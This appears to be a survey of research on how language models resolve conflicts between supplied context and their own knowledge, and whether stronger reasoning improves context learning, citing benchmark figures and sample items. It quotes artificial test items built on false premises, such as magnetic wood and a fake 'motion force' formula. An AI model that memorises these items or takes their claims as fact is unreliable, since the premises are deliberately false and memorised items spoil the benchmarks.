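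Results on inconsistent contexts varied more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o reported the conflict over 93% of the time, while three Phi-3 models averaged 5.8%. Ming and colleagues also tested the instruction to look for conflicts on ordinary passages, where adding it lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85%.

Only the counterfactual items are designed to contradict what models know. In one, the question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage claims over several paragraphs that wood is magnetic, citing invented evidence from Scandinavian shipbuilders. The prompt tells the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context", so the correct answer is that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original science questions correctly without a passage, but when given the counterfactual passages, it gave the answer they supported only 47.5% of the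 time. People scored 95% on a sample.

GPT-4o ranked first of the 18 models when answering without a passage, but 17th when answering from counterfactual passages. Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, rose from eighth to first. But Phi-3-mini detected only 2.6% of the inconsistent contexts, so its top rank may reflect uncritical copying more than careful reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on all three tasks compared with the other models, which shows that a model can recall the facts and still answer from the passage when told to.

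Not all later work uses the benchmark's counterfactual items. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training frontier models, uses only the unanswerable and inconsistent ones. It relates them to legal practice, where a model should not answer when the case materials are incomplete and should point out contradictions.

### The same conflict in different tasks

Early studies of knowledge conflicts disagreed. Some found that models stick to what they know, and others that they follow a coherent passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, argue that the result depends on the task. They took questions with at least two acceptable answers and identified the one each model consistently favored. Then they built several tasks from the same facts:

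- copying out the sentence that answers the question
- answering from the passage alone
- answering from memory and ignoring the passage
- reporting both answers and explaining the disagreement

The passage either agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model might answer that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction would attribute the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one would attribute them to a dance party.

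Every model scored lower when it had to answer from the passage alone and the passage contradicted its prior knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its prior knowledge. Contradictions made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence.

When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake and relied on it too much. It gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and only 33.7% when the passage was a plausible contradiction. Since the same model relied too much on memory in the other task, a score from either task alone would be misleading about which source it relies on more.

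The 33.7% measures how well the model kept to its answer, not how often it was right. The plausible passages came from real sources and supported other acceptable answers, so switching answers could have been reasonable if the prompt hadn't included an instruction to ignore the passages.

How a contradictory passage is presented also affects whether models follow it. Adding an explanation made them follow it more, which helped when they were supposed to use the passage and hurt when they weren't. Repeating the passage helped about as much and interfered less when they were supposed to use their own knowledge. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) also found that a model's answer can change with the stated authority of the source.

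Conflict seems to matter less when a model only has to put data into words. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had models describe factual and false data about Czech and Slovak subjects. With Kimi K3 as the judge, descriptions of false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the difference was three to four times as large.

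When a model is the judge, its own knowledge can also affect how it grades answers based on the context. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the passage recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The expected answer was "yes". A model answered "yes" and repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o, the judge, failed it because the advice was dangerous. On 50 answers, kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human grader, compared with 0.90 between two people. The same bias could affect grading on CL-bench when a rubric contains an altered fact, although it is less likely if the rubric spells out the expected answer.

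### When the supplied facts are true

A context can also contradict a model because the model is wrong or out of date, which is why developers often supply updated facts. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reason with such updates. Its benchmark, TRACK, has 500 problems each in general knowledge, code and mathematics, and a typical problem needs four or five facts.

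One general-knowledge question is where the spouse of the UK prime minister was born. A model may still have Rishi Sunak stored as the prime minister. If the context names Keir Starmer, the model has to use that update to identify his wife and then her birthplace. In code, the update might be that a newer version of a software library has replaced one function with another. In mathematics, it is a step in the solution, such as the length of a triangle's third side.

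Feng and colleagues first ask a model about each fact separately, ten times. If the correct answer isn't the most common one, they count the fact as unknown. They then give the model the whole problem, once without the unknown facts and once with them. They check whether the final answer is correct and whether the written reasoning contains every required fact, a condition they call full knowledge entailment. A solution that meets both conditions gets a "holistic pass".

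These measures separate two kinds of failure:

failure to adopt the facts = 100% − full knowledge entailment

faulty reasoning with the facts = full knowledge entailment − holistic pass

The table applies this to two of the models when they had the missing facts in the context:

| Model and problems | Failed to adopt the facts | Adopted them but answered wrongly | Holistic pass |
|---|---|---|---|
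| Llama-3.2 11B, general knowledge | 86.8% | 0.1% | 13.1% |
| o4-mini, general knowledge | 20.1% | 0.3% | 79.6% |
| o4-mini, code | 23.0% | 36.4% | 40.6% |
| o4-mini, mathematics | 12.7% | 0.1% | 87.2% |

For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, faulty reasoning was a large problem only in code, and the conflict probably had little to do with it. GPT-4.1-mini, which Feng and colleagues treat as the same model without the long thinking, had a gap of 36.0 points even without the updates. Many of its programs used the right functions but still didn't work.

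Failing to adopt one fact also leads models to miss later ones. A model that starts with the wrong prime minister, for example, will usually name the wrong spouse as well. Across all the models, 8–15% of the required facts were the first ones missing from a solution, and another 8–32% were missing after such a failure.

### Can updates make answers worse?

Feng and colleagues report that models can perform worse when given updates than when given none. This happened in several of their tests, but the evidence is weaker for the simplest method, which adds only the missing facts to the prompt. With that method, the share of correct answers never fell by more than 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, and it often rose a lot. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's share of correct answers in general knowledge rose from 49.8% to 93.7%.

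The larger drops came with more complicated methods. When Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, received the facts and also produced longer reasoning, its share of working programs fell from 39.7% to 32.1%. Because both changed at once, the facts may not have caused the drop. In mathematics, the same change raised Qwen3-4B's correct answers from 74.1% to 87.5%, but its written reasoning left out more of the required facts, and its holistic passes fell from 63.0% to 36.5%.

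Irrelevant facts did clearer damage. In one test, each question came with the missing facts for 500 questions instead of only its own. On general knowledge, the holistic pass rate of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, though GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%. Qwen3-1.7B's rate was still higher than the 4.5% it scored with no facts.

TRACK's measure of adoption is also imperfect. Two judge models rated only 88% of the facts as necessary for their problems. If the unnecessary facts are spread at random, a problem with four facts has a 1 − 0.88^4 = 40% chance of including at least one, and a good solution that leaves it out could fail. Some unknown facts may also involve no conflict, because a model that gets a fact wrong may have no firm belief about it.

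### Applying a rule outside its scope

Models score higher on TRACK when they accept the information in the context. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for the opposite error, applying a rule from the context to questions the rule doesn't cover. Its benchmark, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 questions built from 700 false theories in seven subjects, including physics, biology and history.

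In one example, a user presents a personal theory of mechanics in which a moving object has a "motion force" equal to its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time. Three solved examples follow the formula. The user then asks for the "actual average net force" on a real 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 meters per second in 3 seconds. The two possible answers are:

user's theory: 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons

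standard physics: 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons

The benchmark counts 8 as correct. Li and colleagues call this a Reality answer and 24 a Context answer. Their main measure leaves out responses that match neither:

Reality Rate = Reality answers / (Reality answers + Context answers)

| Model | Reality | Context | Other | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% | 55.1% |
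| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol gave the Reality answer more often than the Context answer. Size didn't help among the Qwen3 base models, which haven't been trained as assistants. Between the smallest and largest models tested, accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%.

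The solved examples influenced the models more than the user's statement of the theory did. Removing only the examples raised the Qwen3 models' Reality Rate by an average of 30 points, while removing only the statement raised it by 8. Removing both raised it by 44 points, to roughly 70%. So even with nothing misleading in the prompt, these models gave the false theory's answer in about three of every ten responses that matched either that answer or the correct one. Some of the errors must come from gaps in the models' knowledge or from common mistakes that the theories imitate.

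The questions are also somewhat ambiguous. A series of solved examples normally implies that the model should continue the pattern, and the main sign that it shouldn't is a word such as "actual". A good tutor would probably give both numbers and explain why the theory is wrong, but the benchmark has no category for that. If a response contains both answers, the scoring program uses the one in the conclusion, or the later one if both are there. In a check of 100 such responses, the program agreed with human graders on 90. It correctly classified all 43 that the graders considered Context answers but only 47 of the 54 they considered Reality answers, so its mistakes tend to lower the Reality Rate.

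### Which answer should count as correct?

FaithEval would reward a model for answering that wood is magnetic, while FakeContext-Bench penalizes a model for similarly accepting false physics. A model that scores high on one could therefore score low on the other without either score being wrong.

The best argument for following the context is that the model often can't know that its own information is out of date. A company that supplies its new refund policy doesn't want answers based on the old one. But people who ask factual questions usually want the truth. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that both answers were faithful to their sources, a joke on a web forum and a satirical online article.

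Asking a model to check the context doesn't necessarily help. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models news questions with false passages and always counted the true answer as correct. In one prompt, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. In another, they told it to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage or decline. On events from before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 gave the passage's false answer 42.7% of the time with the first prompt and 74.8% with the second. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%.

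Lai and Huang attribute much of this to the priority the second prompt gives the passage. A false passage can be relevant, detailed and consistent, so it can pass a check that doesn't compare it with anything else. The verification prompt also made GPT-5.1 decline more often when the passage was true, and the model's accuracy on those passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%.

The models still had the knowledge. GPT-5.1 gave the planted false answer to 552 questions that it had answered correctly under the first prompt. A third prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge, restored 546 of the correct answers. The prompts differ in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one instruction. But it shows that a low accuracy score may reflect the instructions more than the model's ability.

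### How reliable is the context?

Pham and Tran argue that no fixed preference can be right everywhere, because the best choice depends on how often the context is correct. Suppose that an answer scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and let π be the share of contexts that are right. A model that always follows the context has an expected score of

π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1

A model that always ignores the context scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if its own knowledge is right 70% of the time. Following the context scores higher only when π is above 0.7. π might be close to 1 for a curated company manual and much lower for an open forum.

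A good system would also weigh the evidence in each case, such as the model's confidence, but it would still need an estimate of π. Pham and Tran tested thirteen existing methods on questions with right and wrong versions of the same context, and none did well on both versions. Their own system takes π as a setting. It helped when the model knew the subject and the context was unreliable, but not on housing-law questions, where the model's own answers were mostly wrong.

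This argument applies to contexts that report facts about the world, but not to contexts that set rules. A contract can define a month as 28 days, and a shogi variant can allow two pawns in a column, without being wrong about the calendar or standard shogi. When a model answers questions about that contract or game, the context should completely override its prior knowledge. Most of CL-bench's invented laws, languages and games set rules in this way, so the benchmark can reasonably require models to follow them.

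### Stating the scope

Many disputed cases have a clear answer if the prompt states what the context applies to. In the "motion force" example, the correct answer is 8 newtons because the user asks about the actual force. With the same formula, examples and numbers, the correct answer would be 24 newtons if the user had asked for the force according to the theory. A model might reasonably add that the theory is false.

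Li and colleagues made two such versions of every question. Both stated that the rule applied to the question, so the Context answer became correct. One version described the rule as private or alternative, and the other as official or deployed. A Qwen3-8B model that they had trained to judge when rules apply gave the same answer to both versions 96.8% of the time. This suggests that it wasn't rejecting rules just because they were described as private. But the figure doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that gave the same wrong answer twice would also count as consistent.

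FaithEval's prompt tells the model to use only the context, so GPT-4o's score of 47.5% shows a real failure to follow the instruction, even though many of the answers marked wrong may have been true. The score is weak evidence of what GPT-4o would do for a user who pasted in the same article and simply asked why wood floats. The most helpful reply to that user would give the real explanation and point out that the article is wrong.

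## Does stronger reasoning bring better use of context?

Leading models solve most problems in mathematics competitions, but in CL-bench's original results they solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. This gap alone doesn't show that reasoning and the use of context are separate abilities, because the two tests count success differently.

OpenAI's o3 is an example. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, gave it the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. It solved 48 of them, or 80%, compared with 17.8% of the tasks on CL-bench. But the answer to an AIME problem is a single whole number, while a CL-bench task has 16.6 rubrics on average. If o3 got credit only for solving 16.6 AIME problems in a row, its score would be

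0.80^16.6 = 0.025

or 2.5%. Rubrics for the same task aren't independent problems, so this doesn't make CL-bench the easier test. It does mean that the size of the gap is uninformative. It is more useful to ask whether better reasoners also do better on CL-bench, and whether the same model does better when it thinks for longer.

### What ten models can show

Comparing the ten models' scores on reasoning tests with their CL-bench scores can settle little, because ten models are too few. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the observed correlation were 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.86.

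The choice of models makes the problem worse. All ten are strong reasoners, and most score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can't separate them by reasoning ability. The correlation could be weak among these models but strong among language models in general.

More strikingly, GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower than the older GPT-5.1 with both on high effort. It trailed in nearly all the subcategories, including by 9.6 points on management and 8.9 on experimental data. Each model's overall score varied by less than a point between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

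This result is good evidence that a newer model isn't automatically better at CL-bench, but it doesn't show why. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 repeatedly broke constraints that the material stated outright and lost track of chains of cause and effect in long contexts. The second fault is a failure of reasoning, so the result isn't simply a case of better reasoning with worse use of context. The two models may also differ in how much they think on "high", and GPT-5.1 judged the answers of both.

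### More thinking in the same model

Changing the reasoning effort is a cleaner test, because the model's weights stay the same. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of CL-bench's tasks on low effort and 23.7% on high. The extra thinking therefore removed only about 3% of its failures:

(23.7 − 21.2) / (100 − 21.2) = 0.03

Management and experimental data gained more, at 5.9 points each, although for experimental data that is only about four tasks. GPT-5.2 gained little or nothing on several subcategories and did worse on some.

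Low effort still involves some reasoning, so these figures understate what reasoning contributes. *CL-bench Life* compares eight models with reasoning on and off, and most did better with it on. The gains were largest and most consistent on activity records, such as bank statements and game logs, and uneven on chats and notes. Much of the difficulty with records may lie in adding up many entries, which would be harder for a model that answers directly because it has nowhere to write down subtotals.

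GPT-5.4 also gained more from higher reasoning effort on *CL-bench Life* than GPT-5.1 did on CL-bench. It solved roughly 15% of the tasks at low effort and 22% at extra-high. But the number of reasoning tokens rose steeply, and each further increase brought a smaller improvement.

Models differ greatly in how many reasoning tokens they use to reach a similar score. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 17% of the tasks with an average of 2,700 reasoning tokens, while Seed 2.0 Pro used 6,700 to solve about 15%. *CL-bench Life* concludes that the quality of reasoning matters more than its volume. The comparison between models fits that conclusion, but the models differ in many other ways, and GPT-5.4 did do better when it reasoned more.

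More reasoning usually didn't make the final answers longer. In most model families, they became shorter as the solving rate rose.

### When thinking makes instructions harder to follow

Three papers from May 2025 reported that reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used two tests. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple requirements, such as a minimum number of words. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose requirements can depend on one another.

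They ran each model normally and then with a prompt to reason step by step first. With the second prompt, 13 of 14 models met fewer requirements on IFEval, and all of them met fewer on ComplexBench. They also compared two models with versions built for reasoning. The table shows the average share of requirements met:

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning |
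|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted to reason | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted to reason | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted to reason | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, built-in thinking mode | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |

The large losses came from models not trained to reason at length. The losses for Claude's thinking mode and R1 are small enough to be due to chance. The paper is therefore weak evidence about CL-bench, where all ten models tested were reasoning models.

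Li, Yu and colleagues also read the answers to see what had changed. Reasoning often helped with structure and unusual wording. In one prompt, a user asked for the name of a fashion company in double angle brackets and told the model to repeat the request first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the repetition when answering directly but met both requirements after reasoning. In other cases, the model focused on the content and exceeded a word limit, or added a helpful explanation when the user had asked for only a quotation.

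Their proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They measured the average attention weight on the words that stated a requirement while the model wrote its answer:

attention drop = weight when answering directly − weight after reasoning

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention to the requirement dropped more on average when reasoning had hurt the answer. But part of the drop is automatic. Attention weights add up to 1, so if 400 tokens of reasoning follow a 100-token prompt, the average weight per token falls from 1/100 to 1/500, even if the requirement keeps the same priority relative to other tokens. The reasoning may also restate the requirement, and the model can then attend to the restatement instead. Neither point explains why the drop was larger in the failures, but that difference is only a correlation in a very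 small model.

### Mathematics with formatting rules

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the kind of problem they had been trained to solve. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to AIME problems. Each comes with one to three requirements, such as using no commas or answering in Chinese, and a program checks whether the answer meets them.

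The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on only 50.7% of the problems. Adding the requirements also reduced its share of correct answers from 71.4% to 64.3%.

Across the 23 models that Fu and colleagues compared, those that solved more of the plain math problems also tended to follow all the instructions more often, with a correlation of about 0.77. This is probably because some models are better overall. The result runs opposite to the trade-off that Fu and colleagues describe, in which models that reason better are often worse at following instructions.

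The evidence for a trade-off comes from training and from longer reasoning. Before reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B met all requirements on 16.0% of problems. After training on long worked solutions, it met them on 7.9%, while its average score on mathematics tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, brought the first figure to 10.5% and the mathematics average to 28.4%. Two models already specialized in mathematics lost only about 1 or 2 points on the requirements, but they had started below 10%.

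The decline in instruction following may be due more to the rewards than to stronger reasoning. The training rewarded correct answers but not following instructions. When Fu and colleagues added a small reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer, Qwen2.5-7B met all the requirements on 14.5% of the problems, nearly as many as before training. Its mathematics score was 24.8%, lower than with the reward for correct answers alone but well above its score before training.

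They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on response length. It met all the requirements on 80 problems with a limit of 1,000 tokens and on 60 with a limit of 8,000, while its mathematics score rose from 28.7% to 39.8%. In a separate test, they made the original version of this model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. On grade-school problems, it met fewer requirements the longer it continued. Li, Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful link between reasoning length and instruction-following, possibly because step-by-step prompts produce much shorter reasoning than this kind of training does.

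Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the requirements and the answer. To test this, they repeated the requirements at the end of the reasoning. This raised the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met all the requirements from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%. The improvement fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a reminder just before the answer might help even after short reasoning.

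The finding matters for CL-bench because at least a third of each model's failures there included formatting errors. The models were run on high effort or in thinking mode, so the counts can't show whether less thinking would have avoided some of those errors.

### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Reasoning hurt performance most when a problem resembled a famous one. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed a condition in well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. Their 164 items include 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles.

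One puzzle alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which each pair produces a new pair every month once it matures. Here the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A reasoning model rejected this as too trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence.

Jang and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning. In the last two rows, the reasoning model is a separately trained version of the non-reasoning model.

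| Model | Altered AIME, direct | Altered AIME, reasoning | Altered puzzles, direct | Altered puzzles, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% | 20.8% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% | 29.6% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% | 46.7% | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% | 46.1% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 45.6% | 39.7% | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 45.8% | 42.5% | 30.2% | 38.4% |

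The effect is very large for the Qwen3 models but nearly absent for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the puzzles, where QwQ-32B even improved on its predecessor. The altered AIME set has only 34 problems, so most differences there are within the margin of error. The puzzles are variations on only ten originals.

The models had usually noticed the changed condition. Jang and colleagues used a judge model to check whether the start of each response reflected the conditions as stated. On the puzzles, thinking helped Qwen3-32B notice the condition, raising its pass rate on this check from 84% to 96%. But it also made the model less likely to stick to the condition. Among the responses that passed, only 38% of those with thinking reached the right answer, compared with 74% of those without. In *ICLWorld*, too, most agents that failed had identified the rule correctly.

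Jang and colleagues describe three ways the reasoning went wrong. Models considered so many interpretations that they abandoned the plain one, assumed that the user had made a typing error, or used only some of the conditions. Suspecting an error is sometimes reasonable, because someone who submits a famous problem with one odd word may well have mistyped it. Prompts written to counter these failures raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still slightly below its score without thinking.

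Limiting reasoning isn't a general solution either. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, the model solved 51.5% of the altered AIME problems, but its score on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

These altered problems conflict with what models already know, so reasoning probably does less harm on CL-bench, where the laws and languages are invented. The models in all three papers also date from 2025 or earlier. In the 2026 results from *CL-bench Life*, reasoning helped most models, which suggests that the harm is specific to certain tasks and models.

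### Competition problems told as stories

Another way to test the gap is to present the same mathematics differently. Cao and colleagues rewrote AIME problems, and easier ones from the MATH-500 collection, as short stories. Their benchmark is called ContextMATH (CORE-MATH in their conference abstract).

One AIME problem is to count the ordered triples of positive whole numbers, each at most 3⁶ = 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷ = 2,187. The answer is the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. In the plain story version, the three numbers become the outputs of components in an energy system, and the text includes both 729 and 2,187.

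A harder version hides the conditions. Three drones move a whole number of steps, up to a limit that is some power of 3. The story says that 250 steps are allowed and 2,000 are not, so the limit must be 729. It gives similar clues for 2,187. For the AIME problems, the table shows how many of the 60 each model solved in a single attempt:

| Model | Original | Story | Story with hidden conditions |
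|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 49 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54 | 43 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 39 | 38 |
| o3 | 48 | 42 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 6 | 1 |

All the models lost points on the stories, but the strongest reasoners did far better than GPT-4o. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 tied on the original problems but finished eight problems apart on the hardest version, so models with equal mathematical ability may differ in their skill with stories. With 60 problems and one attempt at each, the gap could also be due to chance.

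Training gives more direct evidence. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 50,000 ordinary mathematics problems. Its score rose from 14.8% to 50.4% on the 2024 AIME, from 11.0% to 39.0% on the story versions, and from 4.8% to 25.2% on those with hidden conditions, although the training contained no stories. Training on stories instead gave higher scores on all three, at 58.3%, 46.4% and 38.8%. Better reasoning therefore carried over to the stories, but practice with stories helped more.

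Cao and colleagues' results are mixed on whether further reasoning training helps models that can already reason solve the story versions, though they write that it doesn't. AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B, which its developers built by giving another reasoning model more training in mathematics, scored 20.4 points higher than that model on the 2024 AIME originals, 8.8 points higher on the stories and 9.6 points higher on those with hidden conditions. In another pair, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra reasoning training scored about a point higher on the originals but 6.5 points lower on the stories.

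### Translating the story into mathematics

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 classify three models' failures on story versions of problems they had solved in the original form. About 80% of these failures involved translating the story into mathematics incorrectly. In one story, a gear may make at most six rotations per minute, so each rotation must take at least 10 seconds, but DeepSeek-R1 missed this limit.

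Cao and colleagues also asked models to write down only the mathematical problem behind each story. GPT-5 did this correctly for 81.4% of the stories, and it solved 82.7% of the problems it had translated correctly. Its results only weakly support their claim that a correct translation is a prerequisite for a correct answer. GPT-5's translation was correct for 85.6% of the problems it solved, only slightly more than the 81.4% expected if translating and solving were unrelated. The link was clearer for the smaller Qwen3-4B, which correctly translated 79.2% of the problems it solved, compared with 61.6% of all problems. GPT-5 wrote the translations in separate responses, so it could mistranslate a story there and still understand it when solving the problem.

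Some of the lost points may also come from the rewriting. In the drone story, the number of steps "must remain below" the limit. Read literally, this excludes 729, which the original problem allows. The number of valid triples then falls from 885,735 to 873,422, and the correct remainder changes from 735 to 422, so a model that followed the wording exactly would be marked wrong. Three experts reviewed the stories, so such errors may be rare, but each problem in this set of 60 accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the score.

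ContextMATH is also only a partial test of context learning. Its stories are short, averaging 133 words, or 176 with hidden conditions, and they teach no new rules. Models can still lose points when they have to work out what the problem is. The hidden conditions also add calculations, so part of that loss comes from ordinary reasoning difficulty.

### The same facts in different formats

Even changing the format without adding a story can affect a model's score, at least when the model is small. In November 2026, the research institute Ai2 released a benchmark of state tracking, or keeping up with facts as they change. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026) gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary the knife just before a murder. The benchmark has four levels of difficulty and presents the same problem in several formats.

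In a note on the website bokonon.ai, Foma (2026) describes Ai2's most surprising result. A model scored near the maximum when the problems looked like RULER, an existing retrieval test, but close to chance when the same problems were presented as a series of spreadsheet edits. The models in this experiment had 275 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a predecessor of one of the models on CL-bench, has 671 billion, more than 2,000 times as many.

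Foma repeated the comparison with three small public models on 76 of the easier problems. These problems ask only for the first value each variable received, so the model has to find information but doesn't have to track changes. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Parameters | RULER format | Spreadsheet edits | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | 85% | 25% | 76% |
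| SmolLM2-360M | 360 million | 97% | 42% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 600 million | 100% | 88% | 100% |

The smallest model solved 47 problems in the RULER format that it failed as spreadsheet edits, and the reverse happened with only one problem. Prompt length can't explain the difference, because the RULER prompts were nearly twice as long as the spreadsheet prompts. Reasoning can't explain it either, because the problems required none.

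The gap between the two formats shrank from 60 points in the smallest model to 12 in the largest. It could disappear in a frontier model, at least on problems this simple. These results therefore justify testing large models in several formats, but they aren't evidence that large models have the same weakness.

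## Do the benchmarks measure reasoning or instruction-following?

Models may score low on CL-bench because they can't learn unfamiliar material and reason with it, or because they learn it well enough but lose all credit for a missing label or a misplaced step. The solving rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Dou and colleagues take a middle position, calling instruction-following and the ability to handle long contexts "necessary but insufficient" for context learning. In their view, instructions are only one kind of knowledge a context can contain, alongside specialist knowledge and laws that a model has to work out from data. A model could therefore do well on existing tests of instruction-following and still fail on CL-bench.

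The claim that both skills are necessary is easy to accept, since many rubrics concern format and strict scoring rejects any answer that fails even one rubric. The evidence that the skills are insufficient is weaker. Dou and colleagues cite GPT-5.2, which lost track of causal chains in long contexts and broke stated constraints, but those are failures of the two skills themselves. To show that the skills aren't enough, they would need a model that has both and still fails, and they don't report how the ten models score on other tests of either skill.

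In their error counts, fewer than half of each model's failed answers contained a format error, so bad formatting can't explain all the failures.

Jin and colleagues lean further toward instruction-following, arguing that models often follow the main line of reasoning but miss scattered requirements around it. Zhong and colleagues make the most detailed case for a similar view, based on a classification of nearly every rubric in the benchmark.

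### Content and specification

Zhong and colleagues sorted 31,592 rubrics, 15 fewer than the published total, into two main types. A rubric is a content requirement if the verdict depends on which facts or conclusions the answer states. It is a specification requirement if the verdict depends on whether the answer follows a local rule about form, procedure, checks or required action, with those facts held fixed.

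In the event-log task, naming event 4072 as the anomaly, in any wording, is a content requirement, while writing the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" is a specification requirement.

GPT-5.1 and a fixed program each labeled every rubric. GPT-5.1 read the rubric together with the task's full context, while the program looked for cues such as the phrases "must include" and "format as" or a reference to a required structure. If the two labels differed, or if the program wasn't confident enough to decide, the rubric counted as ambiguous. One ambiguous rubric requires a summary table of all the anomalies with their times, which concerns both the facts and the format.

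By this method, 55.4% of the rubrics are specification requirements, 22.6% are content requirements and 22.0% are ambiguous. Three PhD-level annotators then labeled a random sample of 300 rubrics without seeing the classifiers' labels. Their majority verdict matched more than 90% of the labels that weren't ambiguous.

Requiring agreement makes each label more reliable, but it may distort the totals. A rubric that says an answer "must include" a certain sales figure is about content but is worded like a specification, so it could easily be labeled ambiguous. If every ambiguous rubric were really about content, specifications would still outnumber content rubrics, 55.4% to 44.6%. If 10% of the labels were also wrong, all in the same direction, the share of specifications would fall to about 48%. Specifications are therefore very likely the larger group, and probably a majority.

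### What the specifications ask for

Zhong and colleagues divide the specification requirements into eight subtypes. The last column shows how many GPT-5.1 met on medium reasoning effort.

| Subtype | Share of specifications | Share of all rubrics | Met by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation or edge case | 42.9% | 23.8% | 81.0% |
| Exclusion or prohibition | 14.7% | 8.1% | 80.1% |
| Order or sequence | 12.6% | 7.0% | 68.4% |
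| Required structure | 9.5% | 5.3% | 78.4% |
| Grounding in the source | 6.2% | 3.4% | 79.1% |
| Coverage or completeness | 4.6% | 2.5% | 65.9% |
| Exact phrase | 3.0% | 1.7% | 66.4% |
| Role, tone or style | 1.2% | 0.7% | 59.1% |

The subtypes add up to only 94.7% of the specifications, and the paper doesn't explain the other 927 rubrics.

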